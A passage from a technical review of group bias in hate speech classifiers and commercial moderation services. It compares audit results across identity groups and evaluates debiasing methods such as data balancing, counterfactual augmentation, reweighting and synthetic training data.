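The auditor usually starts by comparing the service's error rates between groups on labelled texts. Identity-swap tests then show whether changing the group named in a text changes its score, and masking individual words shows which ones the score depends on. None of this requires access to the model, but the auditor has to make choices that affect the result, since a service may return scores for 16 categories without stating which ones count as hate speech or where to set the threshold. Fees and rate limits also limit how many texts the auditor can test, and the company can change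 its model at any time.

### Five commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to five services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. The texts were all in English and came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open hostility. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts with implied stereotypes, and ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-generated sentences, contain mostly implicit hate.

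The services differed in the errors they made, as their results on two of the datasets show.

| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | FNR, Civil Comments | FPR, ToxiGen | FNR, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

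OpenAI's reported false negative rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half the ToxiGen sentences are hateful, so the reported false negative and false positive rates would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%. That accuracy and the reported F1 score both imply a false negative rate of about 54%. Perspective almost never flagged harmless ToxiGen sentences but missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences.

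To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used pinned AUC. For each group, they mixed its texts half and half with texts drawn at random from the whole dataset, then calculated the AUC of the mixture. If half the texts in each part are hateful, four kinds of pair count about equally:

Pinned AUC ≈ (subgroup AUC + BPSN AUC + BNSP AUC + background AUC) / 4

A low value therefore indicates a problem, but not whether the service flags too many harmless texts about the group or misses hateful ones. The table below shows the published values averaged over the five services. The audit gives no HateXplain values for disabled or Latino people.

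| Group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Asian people | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Latino people | 0.83 | – | 0.72 |
| Disabled people | 0.77 | – | 0.73 |
| Black people | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Muslims | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

These averages only partly support the audit's conclusions. Hartmann and colleagues write that women received the most accurate moderation, followed by Black people. Women rank near the top on all three datasets, but Black people rank seventh of eight on Civil Comments, fifth of six on HateXplain and fourth of eight on ToxiGen. LGBTQ+ people rank last on two datasets and first on the third.

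The low averages for disabled and Jewish people come largely from Google. Its pinned AUC for disabled people was 0.45 on Civil Comments and 0.41 on ToxiGen, both worse than guessing. Without Google, the ToxiGen average for disabled people rises to 0.81, second only to women, and the HateXplain average for Jewish people rises from 0.75 to 0.86. Hartmann and colleagues name Microsoft as the weakest service for Muslims, but Google scored lower for them on all three datasets.

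The ranking of groups can also reverse between services. On ToxiGen, Google did best on women (0.76) and worst on disabled people (0.41), while OpenAI did worst on women (0.82) and best on disabled people (0.93). The test set had only 202 sentences about women, so small differences for that group may be noise.

Google's results may arise because some of its 16 categories, including "Health" and "Religion & belief", label a text's topic rather than its harmfulness. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, found that Google scored harmless texts about disability highly for health and texts about non-Christian religions highly for religion. Hartmann and colleagues used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant to each dataset. If they included these two topic categories, harmless sentences about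 disabled people, Jews and Muslims would have counted as hate speech. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

### How group names and other words affect the score

In the same audit, Hartmann and colleagues ran an identity-swap test that paired terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" and "woman" with "man". They compared scores in 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. The perturbation score is the dominant version's score minus the marginalised version's, so it is negative when the service scores the marginalised version higher.

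All five services scored sentences about LGBTQ+ people higher than the same sentences about straight people. The average perturbation score was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". The differences were small for women and Black people. Most services scored sentences about Latino people lower than the same sentences about white people, which Hartmann and colleagues attribute to a lack of hateful examples about Latinos in the training data. Amazon showed the strongest bias, against Muslims and Jews, but only on harmless sentences. OpenAI showed the least bias overall. The test included only 31 pairs about disability, too few to support a conclusion about disabled people.

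Google showed no large bias against Muslims here, which Hartmann and colleagues found hard to reconcile with its many false positives. Topic labels could explain both results. A sentence about Christians is as much about religion as one about Muslims, so replacing one group with the other would leave the religion score about the same.

The researchers then used Shapley values to estimate how much each word contributed to the services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. A word's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added to many combinations of the other words. Terms such as "gay" and "jews" raised the scores of harmless texts. For Google, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words in these texts were identity terms. In hateful texts that the services missed, positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" lowered the score. For Google's misses on HateXplain, the five most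 influential words included "feminine", "asian" and "girls". The analysis covered only errors, so it does not show how often the same words led to correct answers.

Two of the researchers also read 2,014 of the misclassified texts. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives but only 6% of Perspective's. Depending on the service, the two researchers disagreed with the dataset's label for 7% to 12% of the supposed misses and 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower than measured.

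### Seven systems and 125 groups

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) uses over 1.3 million sentences built from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most also end with a call to act against the group. Each group has 7,668 hateful sentences, identical across groups except for the group named. About 380,000 other sentences are positive or neutral.

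Researchers tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Scores for particular groups also varied between systems. Hateful sentences about Christians scored 0.59 on average with Perspective and GPT-4o, 0.81 with OpenAI's moderation service and 0.97 with Mistral's.

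Averaged over all systems, hateful sentences about sexual orientation scored highest (0.82), and those about interest groups such as animal rights activists scored lowest (0.50). Five of the eight terms in the sexual orientation category are slurs, so its high score does not mean that gay people are better protected than other groups. The low scores for interest groups may be correct under rules that do not protect those groups.

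Each of the four language models gave a rating from 1 to 10 and a separate yes-or-no flag. Fasching and Lelkes used both to estimate a decision boundary for each group. They fitted a curve for the probability that the model flags a sentence with score s:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

The boundary is the score at which this probability reaches 50%, or −a/b. A model that applied the same rule to every group would have the same boundary for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral Large's boundary was about 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. However, it often refused to rate sentences with slurs. Claude and GPT-4o had boundaries near zero for the most severe slurs because they flagged almost every sentence containing them.

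A website that ignored a model's flags and applied its own threshold to the ratings would therefore change which groups it protects most. OpenAI's moderation service used a fixed threshold of about 0.40 for all groups, and Mistral's used one of about 0.63. A shared threshold does not ensure equal treatment, because the scores still depend on the targeted group.

The choice of prompt explains little of the disagreement between systems. When Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, each language model's answers stayed largely consistent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* similarly reports that assigning political personas to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models affected their hate speech detection less than the targeted group or model size did.

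Positive sentences without slurs received average scores below 0.02 from most systems, but about 0.1 from Perspective and Mistral's moderation service. Mistral's service scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. The study classifies such praise as harmless, but many moderators would want to remove it. The systems also disagreed about positive sentences that contained slurs against Black people. Claude scored these between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

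### Over-flagging of harmless speech

Proebsting and colleagues studied only over-flagging. Their measure, speech suppression, is the FPR for texts about a group divided by the FPR for all texts. A value of 2 means that a service wrongly flags texts about the group at twice its overall rate. For services that return only scores, they compared median scores of harmless texts instead. They tested Perspective, Google, OpenAI, Llama Guard and Claude, which they gave a moderation prompt from its developer, Anthropic.

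The nine groups were men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people. On comments, tweets and similar short texts, the worst-affected group was LGBT people for Perspective (1.58), non-Christians for OpenAI's flags (2.19) and white people for Llama Guard (2.33) and Claude (1.97). Every service gave texts about non-Christians higher scores or flagged them more often, even after the researchers accounted for text length and the other groups mentioned. This category combines Muslims, Jews and others, so the results do not show which of them fared worst.

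The researchers also tested longer texts, mainly film and television synopses. They counted a synopsis as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, or the episode had an equivalent rating. On these texts, men had the highest value for both OpenAI's flags (5.05) and Claude (2.96). Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable texts about men. The plots may explain this better than the mention of men, since 32 of a sample of 50 texts that Claude wrongly flagged involved violence.

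The results were different for template sentences. Perspective's median score for harmless sentences was 3.6 times its overall median when they mentioned LGBT people and half its overall median when they mentioned women. OpenAI wrongly flagged sentences about LGBT people at 3.6 times its overall rate and wrongly flagged none about women. OpenAI had used similar templates in training to reduce this bias, and its false positive rate fell to nearly zero for most groups, but not for LGBT or straight people. Claude's corresponding ratios were 0.7 for LGBT people, 1.6 for women and 5.2 for white people.

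A more recent study also found many false positives for gay people, but its figures are doubtful. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier test of how well classifiers detect hate speech written by language models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, including one that expressed happiness about being gay. These counts total 595, but the study's design produced only 486 texts per group.

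All but one of the other classifiers showed the same problem. Becker and colleagues blame the thresholds they chose to maximise the overall F1 score, because the problem disappeared when they reran the test on the original study's results. If they are right, a threshold chosen for the best average result caused severe over-flagging for one group. But the same thresholds applied to all groups, so they alone do not explain why gay people were affected so much more than others.

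### How the mix of datasets changes the ranking

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, the tool that moderates live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. They sent over 107,000 messages to channels that only they could see and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages at its strictest setting.

AutoMod has separate filters for several kinds of discrimination. The table shows the share of relevant hateful messages that each filter caught. DynaHate is a set of sentences written to fool classifiers.

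| Filter | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 22.4% | 44.2% | 2.9% | 10.6% |
| Misogyny | 27.3% | 25.8% | 3.9% | 19.0% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 17.3% | 20.5% | 6.6% | 12.3% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 32.0% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 17.5% |

In Shukla and colleagues' figures, AutoMod caught a smaller share of hatred based on disability than of hatred based on race, ethnicity and religion, although they write that the latter share, 12.3%, was the smallest. The disability filter did better than the race filter on two of the three datasets. Its combined result is low because at least 60% of the disability messages must have come from ToxiGen, where every filter did badly, compared with about a third of the misogyny messages. If the three datasets had equal weight, the disability filter would have the highest average, at 23%, followed by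 21% for sex, sexuality and gender, 19% for misogyny and 15% for race, ethnicity and religion.

AutoMod relied heavily on slurs. When the researchers replaced the group's name with a slur in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. Even at a more lenient setting, it also blocked 89.5% of a set of harmless sentences that used sensitive words to educate or empower, which Twitch's guidelines allow. Groups whose attackers mostly use slurs will therefore appear better protected in a test like this than groups whose attackers use stereotypes.

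### Why hatred of women can look both easy and hard to detect

In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, the services distinguished hateful from harmless texts about women better than texts about most other groups. Yet in identity-swap tests such as Wang and Song's, several models missed hate speech against women more often than otherwise identical hate speech against other groups.

These studies' results differ partly because they tested different classifiers. The clearest gaps for women appeared in a BERT model and in language models such as GPT-3.5 and Hy4, but the commercial audit tested none of these. It did test Perspective, but neither Perspective nor OpenAI's newer moderation model showed such a gap on HateCheck.

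The choice of metric could produce both results even for a single classifier, because FNR depends on the threshold and AUC does not. Suppose that harmless sentences about women score between 0.1 and 0.2 and hateful ones between 0.3 and 0.6. AUC within the group is then 1.0, but a threshold of 0.5 misses many of the hateful sentences. Scores for women seem to be low. In an example from the commercial audit, "Being Female is fun" averaged 0.16 across the services, the lowest of the seven groups shown, compared with 0.42 for the same sentence about Muslims.

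Pinned AUC can hide such a shift, because lower scores for women reduce BNSP AUC but raise BPSN AUC. If all four parts of pinned AUC start at 0.85, and BNSP AUC falls to 0.75 while BPSN AUC rises to 0.93, their average drops only to 0.845. The perturbation scores would not reveal the shift either, because the audit compared women only with men, whose scores were about as low.

Differences between groups may also reflect the composition of the datasets. A toxic comment in Civil Comments that mentions women may contain swearing aimed at someone else, so a service can do well on such comments without recognising misogyny. Identity-swap tests avoid this problem. The size of the HateXplain sample is unclear, since tables in the audit give 1,748, 14,000 and 50,000 posts.

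But the difference between AUC and FNR cannot explain every result, because some of the Gemma and Qwen models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* also had their lowest AUC on hate against women. To find out how much hatred of women it misses, a website needs to measure the FNR at its own threshold, on posts like those it receives.

### Services still in use

Some of these results describe systems that are being phased out. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and OpenAI has replaced the text-only moderation model that Hartmann and colleagues tested with omni-moderation, which Fasching and Lelkes studied, as did Becker and colleagues. The four general-purpose language models that Fasching and Lelkes tested date from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones.

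Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the five services' documentation and found no information on fairness evaluations from Amazon, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. Jigsaw published more about Perspective, including AUC values of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. The audit measured an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Customers who rely on a developer's overall figures may therefore overestimate how well a service will work on their site, and they cannot tell from those figures which groups it protects least.

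## Balancing, swapping and relabelling training examples

Developers who train their own classifier can add or drop training examples, swap the group that an example names, or correct its label. Each change addresses a particular cause of error, so it mainly helps the groups affected by that cause and can leave others worse off.

### Adding harmless sentences that name a group

The most direct remedy for over-flagging is to add harmless training comments that name the affected group. Dixon and colleagues checked 51 identity terms and added harmless text for those with the greatest imbalance. They stopped when the toxic share of the texts containing a term matched the toxic share of the whole dataset. If a term appears in T toxic and H harmless comments, and a share p of all comments is toxic, the number of harmless texts to add is:

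n = T/p − (T + H)

They applied this rule separately to texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their model was sensitive to length.

If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, "gay" appeared in about 370 toxic comments and 270 harmless ones. The rule then requires about 3,200 more harmless texts containing "gay", roughly two-thirds of the 4,620 texts the researchers added in total. It requires none for "atheist", "heterosexual" or "bisexual", which were no more common in toxic comments than in others.

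Harmless comments containing the affected terms were scarce, so the researchers took text from Wikipedia articles and assumed that it was harmless. Raters confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then trained the classifier ten times on each of three datasets: the original data, the original data plus the targeted additions, and the original data plus 4,620 randomly chosen article texts.

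On template sentences, the average AUC was 0.952 with the original data, 0.960 with the targeted additions and 0.946 with the random ones, so the gain came from the identity terms rather than the extra data. On ordinary comments, AUC stayed between 0.957 and 0.960. These averages combine all the terms, so they do not show which groups benefited. Jigsaw's similar additions to Perspective left out Black and Asian people, and results on real comments did not improve for those groups.

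Adding only harmless text also risks teaching the classifier to lower the score of any comment that names the group, including hateful ones, so a developer who uses this method needs to check the group's FNR as well.

### Equalising groups and swapping names

Developers can also balance the comments they already have. Group balancing uses the same number of training comments for each group. Group-class balancing also equalises the number of toxic and harmless comments within each group, so that a group's name no longer predicts the label. Reweighting, which changes how much each example counts, can have a similar effect.

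Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of training sentences with the named group swapped and the label kept. If "woman" appears mostly in sexist posts in the training data, a classifier may flag "You are a good woman". Adding the same sentences about men, with the same labels, should make the classifier less likely to treat "woman" and "man" differently. The method requires the label to remain correct after the swap, which is not the case for stereotypes specific to one group.

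In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. They left out comments with slurs against these groups. The test on Civil Comments used 2,000 comments for each racial and gender group and 1,000 for each religious group.

They also tested three methods that change the training procedure. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Attention entropy discourages the classifier from concentrating on a few words. Causal debiasing aims to keep predictions stable under changes to features that are irrelevant to the label.

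The researchers measured disparity by adding up each group's distance from the groups' average. For race and gender, which have two groups each, this equals the gap between the two groups. For the three religions, the gap between the best- and worst-treated group is 75% to 100% of the disparity. A second measure, called swap sensitivity here, is how much the probability of the classifier's original answer changes, on average, when the group named in a comment is replaced with another.

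The table gives the results for BERT on Civil Comments, in percentage points except for accuracy. Each cell lists race / gender / religion.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Swap sensitivity | FPR disparity | FNR disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 78.38 / 88.05 / 85.93 | 3.17 / 0.66 / 1.27 | 0.50 / 0.03 / 5.77 | 10.04 / 11.98 / 30.90 |
| Group balancing | 79.25 / 87.25 / 86.83 | 3.79 / 0.42 / 2.01 | 0.25 / 1.73 / 11.53 | 10.46 / 5.38 / 30.31 |
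| Group-class balancing | 78.00 / 87.02 / 85.77 | 4.43 / 0.98 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 0.99 / 3.09 | 10.63 / 7.26 / 33.14 |
| CDA | 76.83 / 86.70 / 84.83 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.90 | 5.88 / 2.00 / 5.67 | 18.45 / 7.57 / 24.12 |
| Dropout | 78.53 / 88.20 / 85.03 | 3.43 / 0.52 / 1.51 | 0.78 / 1.46 / 5.93 | 10.82 / 3.50 / 27.16 |
| Attention entropy | 79.15 / 87.67 / 84.93 | 2.95 / 0.67 / 1.58 | 0.99 / 0.10 / 4.99 | 11.71 / 7.11 / 26.52 |
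| Causal debiasing | 78.80 / 86.17 / 86.40 | 3.83 / 0.48 / 2.10 | 3.90 / 0.46 / 8.82 | 7.98 / 10.67 / 30.46 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that no method consistently reduces bias on all measures and for all three bias types. Group balancing, for example, more than halved the gender gap in missed toxic comments but doubled the religious disparity in false positives.

### Why CDA can widen a gap

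Counterfactual data augmentation cut BERT's sensitivity to swapped race terms from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the gap in false negative rate between comments about Black people and comments about white people grew from 10.04 to 18.45 points. The gap in false negative rate between religious groups fell from 30.90 to 24.12 points.

The two results for race are compatible. Swap sensitivity compares the same comment with different groups named, while FNR compares different comments, which also vary in topic and wording. A classifier may learn to use a group's name to offset such differences, and CDA removes that adjustment.

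The other figures for race fit this explanation. The gap in FPR rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, while the gap in accuracy barely changed, from 2.05 to 2.35. This would happen if the classifier became more likely to flag comments about one race, toxic or not, giving that group more false positives and fewer misses. The published disparities do not show which race this was.

Wang and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained both models on all three bias types together, and repeated the tests on a second dataset, Jigsaw, giving eight set-ups in total. CDA reduced swap sensitivity for race, gender and religion in all eight. But it widened the racial gap in FPR in all eight and the racial gap in FNR in seven. The religious gap in FNR narrowed in only three, so the improvement in the table is not typical.

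Group-class balancing reduced the religious disparity in FPR in six of the eight set-ups but increased the religious disparity in FNR, also in six. A developer who measured only FPR would usually have considered it a success.

Some of these changes are probably noise. In a separate experiment with three training runs, BERT without mitigation had a racial FNR gap of 8.85 points instead of 10.04. Disparities in FPR and FNR on a validation set also predicted the ranking of models on the test set no better than chance. The Civil Comments validation sets had 500 comments for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion, so the method with the smallest gap on samples of that size may not have the smallest gap in use.

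Results also depended on the dataset. Causal debiasing reduced swap sensitivity for gender in every set-up on Civil Comments but in none on Jigsaw. For religion, it helped in one of four set-ups on Civil Comments and in all four on Jigsaw. Both datasets come from the same commenting platform, so results on other kinds of text could differ even more.

### Penalising reliance on group names

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to rely less on identity terms without changing the examples. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

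Total loss = classification loss + α × reliance on identity terms

One way to estimate reliance is to hide the identity term and measure how much the classifier's probability changes. Other estimates use the model's attention or its gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word's representation. The researchers tried several values of α and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data.

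The penalty consistently reduced gaps in FNR for race, gender and religion. With one gradient-based estimate, BERT's racial gap in FNR fell from 8.85 to 2.14 points, while accuracy fell from 78.97% to 77.98%. However, the racial gap in FPR rose from 1.04 to 3.34 points, even though the researchers had selected those models for a small FPR gap.

Models were selected separately for each fairness measure, so a single classifier might not achieve all the reported gains. This selection may also give the penalty an advantage over methods such as counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

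Combining the penalty with CDA reduced swap sensitivity for race to 0.001 points. The researchers reported only swap sensitivity for the combined methods, so it is unclear whether they also avoid CDA's larger gap in missed toxic comments.

### Telling a language model to be fair

Prompts can target the same bias in language models without further training. Wang and colleagues tested three changes to a basic moderation prompt on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They added examples of toxic and harmless comments about each group, asked the model to imagine a world without the relevant bias, or told it not to rely on stereotypes.

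Adding examples reduced swap sensitivity in Llama on Civil Comments but increased it in both Qwen models, for all three bias types. Telling the models to imagine an unbiased world made Llama and Qwen3-4B more sensitive to swaps of race and gender terms. Only the instruction not to rely on stereotypes reduced swap sensitivity in every case, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for evaluating other methods.

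The same instruction had uneven effects on errors. The table shows the religious disparities before and after it, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | FPR disparity | FNR disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Civil Comments | 36.81 → 7.00 | 2.95 → 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, Civil Comments | 21.07 → 4.67 | 5.17 → 5.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, Civil Comments | 42.05 → 28.60 | 3.02 → 7.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Jigsaw | 31.87 → 3.97 | 8.33 → 36.36 |
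| Qwen3-4B, Jigsaw | 17.40 → 3.13 | 5.89 → 26.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, Jigsaw | 18.59 → 14.22 | 6.30 → 2.10 |

The instruction narrowed the disparity in over-flagging every time, but on Jigsaw it greatly widened the disparity in missed toxic comments for two of the three models. Llama's accuracy on the religious comments in Jigsaw rose from 65.17% to 87.17%, probably because it flagged far fewer comments overall. Flagging fewer comments helps accuracy when most are harmless, but it can let more abuse through. The Jigsaw test had only 200 comments per religion, so the false negative rates are based on few toxic comments.

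Language models also detect their own bias poorly. When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to report whether stereotypes had influenced its answers about race, it flagged 86 of the 4,000 answers. On average, the flagged answers were less sensitive to swaps than the rest.

### Dialect bias and wrong labels

Balancing and swapping group names cannot remove bias against posts that name no group. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among, but not exclusive to, African Americans. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. All five classifiers showed racial bias, flagging tweets in AAE as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

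In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced part of the problem to the annotators. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English and correlated this with the tweet's label. The correlation was much stronger for offensive or abusive language than for hate speech. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, it was 0.42 for the label "offensive" and −0.06 for "hate speech". In another of about 100,000, it was 0.36 for "abusive" and 0.14 for "hateful".

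Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. Some of the original labels probably reflected annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect, because annotators were significantly less likely to label AAE tweets offensive when the researchers drew their attention to a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. The correlation between AAE and offensive labels does not by itself prove that the labels are wrong, since AAE tweets in the collections could have been offensive more often.

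Researchers in 2021 tested whether changes to training could remove this bias. One approach dropped "easy" examples, which a classifier can get right using shortcuts such as the presence of a swear word. With fewer of these, the classifier should have to learn more about context. Another approach trained the classifier alongside a deliberately biased model, so that it would learn what the biased model did not capture.

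Both approaches left most of the dialect bias in place. Neither corrects the labels, and filtering keeps hard examples, which may include inoffensive tweets in African American English that annotators labelled toxic.

Relabelling worked better. The researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in more standard English and kept a toxic label only if a classifier also labelled the rewritten version toxic. This reduced the association between dialect and toxicity, although the new labels depended on imperfect translations and an imperfect classifier.

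Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, tried to make the classifier ignore dialect. They used the collection of about 100,000 tweets and added an adversary, a second classifier that predicts a tweet's dialect from the main model's internal representation. Training pushes the main model towards representations that the adversary cannot use to predict dialect. They trained the two models alternately in one version and together in the other.

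The researchers used equal numbers of tweets in AAE and in "white-aligned" English, their term for language more typical of white users. Each dialect kept roughly its original mix of labels in one training set, while both dialects had the same mix in the other. The table shows the share of non-abusive tweets that the model wrongly labelled abusive.

| Label mix and method | AAE | White-aligned English | Gap |
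|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, no adversary | 8.9% | 4.5% | 4.4 points |
| Original mix, trained in turn | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 points |
| Original mix, trained together | 8.9% | 4.4% | 4.5 points |
| Same mix, no adversary | 10.7% | 4.9% | 5.8 points |
| Same mix, trained in turn | 8.6% | 4.7% | 3.9 points |
| Same mix, trained together | 8.6% | 5.9% | 2.7 points |

The adversary narrowed the gap only when both dialects had the same mix of labels. Compared with the original mix and no adversary, the setup with the smallest gap lowered the error rate for AAE only from 8.9% to 8.6%. The gap shrank mostly because errors on white-aligned English increased, and overall accuracy fell from 80.1% to 74.9%.

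These error rates are also uncertain because the test labels came from the same annotation process as the training labels. If annotators labelled a harmless AAE tweet abusive, a classifier that also labels it abusive is scored as correct. The test can therefore understate over-flagging and penalise a classifier without that bias.

### Adding synthetic hate speech

For groups with few hateful training examples, developers can have language models write more. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang and colleagues did this for 34 groups. They combined general descriptions of people with profiles that GPT-4o inferred from hateful posts on the forum 4chan. They then asked eight language models to write short monologues in which these characters expressed positive or negative views of each group.

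The researchers ran six classifiers on the resulting 791,283 texts and labelled a text hateful if at least four classified it as hateful. From these, they built a training set of 67,452 texts with up to 1,000 hateful and as many harmless ones for each group. The largest group has 1.17 times as many examples as the smallest, compared with 894 times in HateXplain.

Zhang and colleagues were motivated partly by Llama Guard 3's uneven performance across six identity categories. Its F1 score ranged from 78.3% for sexuality to 89.6% for religion. They did not retrain Llama Guard 3 or report category scores for the models they did train, so it is unknown whether the synthetic data would narrow this gap.

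The closest evidence comes from tests of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. The researchers selected 12 groups on which it did badly. For each group, they compared its F1 scores without training, after training on about 2,000 texts about that group, and after training on the full set.

| Targeted group | No training | That group only | All 34 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 25.5% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
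| People with physical disabilities | 9.8% | 57.0% | 75.5% |
| Migrant workers | 33.2% | 69.2% | 84.3% |
| Muslims | 37.9% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Asian people | 29.2% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| Women | 23.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Gay people | 18.6% | 47.7% | 68.0% |
| People with cognitive disabilities | 17.6% | 42.7% | 77.6% |
| Black people | 39.3% | 63.4% | 79.6% |
| White people | 30.4% | 45.7% | 81.7% |
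| Christians | 33.7% | 37.7% | 86.5% |
| Men | 38.5% | 41.1% | 84.5% |

Full training raised scores for every group and narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest from 29.5 to 20.8 points. Afterwards, scores were lowest for Asian and gay people, well below those for men and Christians, although the training set had nearly equal numbers of examples for each group. The model's initial scores were so low that almost any relevant training should have raised them, so the gains may not carry over to a strong classifier.

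Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of full training over single-group training to patterns that carry over between groups, but the full set was also about 34 times larger. In a separate test with a different model, they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and increased the number of groups from one to 34. Average F1 rose by 1.8 points according to their table and 0.4 according to their text. Either gain is small compared with the 24-point average advantage of full training, so much of that advantage may come from the amount of data.

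The researchers also generated 540 examples about six newer topics, including hatred of Asian people during the pandemic, ageism and the war in Ukraine. Training on these examples raised F1 for every topic in all three classifiers. The gap between the best and worst topic fell from 35.0 to 22.3 points in one classifier, from 36.0 to 18.0 in another and from 17.2 to 15.3 in the third.

Synthetic data raised the score of LFTW-RoBERTa, an existing hate speech classifier, from 79.4% to 87.8% on text written by language models but lowered it from 72.4% to 69.2% on HateXplain's human-written posts. The results for the 12 groups come from machine-written text, so they may overstate the benefit on a real platform.

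The labels can also reproduce the biases of the six classifiers that voted on them, including Llama Guard 3. If three of them miss a hateful text about gay people, it can be labelled harmless in the training set. Annotators agreed with 87% of the labels in a sample of 400, but the researchers did not report agreement for each group. Texts with two or three votes for "hateful" count as harmless. They made up 6.5% of the texts about straight people, 14.9% about non-binary people and 17.1% about white people. Label quality may therefore vary between groups even if each group has the same number of examples.

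## Training objectives, thresholds and deferral to human reviewers

Developers can keep the same training examples and change how much each one counts, what the classifier learns to ignore, or how a site uses the scores. Most of these methods require knowing which groups a comment mentions, and several reduce one kind of error for a group by increasing the other.

### Reweighting

In ordinary training every example has the same influence, so the classifier learns mostly from common kinds of comment. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure prediction, by a weight. A common choice gives the same total weight to every combination of group and label:

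w = N / (G × n)

Here N is the number of training examples, G the number of combinations and n the number of examples in a given combination. Suppose there are 100,000 examples and 20 combinations. If 500 of the examples are harmless comments about Muslims, each would get a weight of 10, and if 50,000 are harmless comments that mention no group, each would get 0.1.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, derived a weight that removes the link between a group's name and the label:

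w = Q(y) / P(y | z)

Each comment gets a weight of Q(y)/P(y | z), where Q(y) is the share of all comments that have label y, and P(y | z) is the share with that label among comments that name group z. In the Wikipedia comments, 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% overall. A harmless comment containing the word gets a weight of 0.904/0.426, or about 2.1, and a toxic one gets 0.096/0.574, or about 0.17. Toxic comments then make up 9.6% of the total weight of comments containing "gay", the same as their share of the whole dataset.

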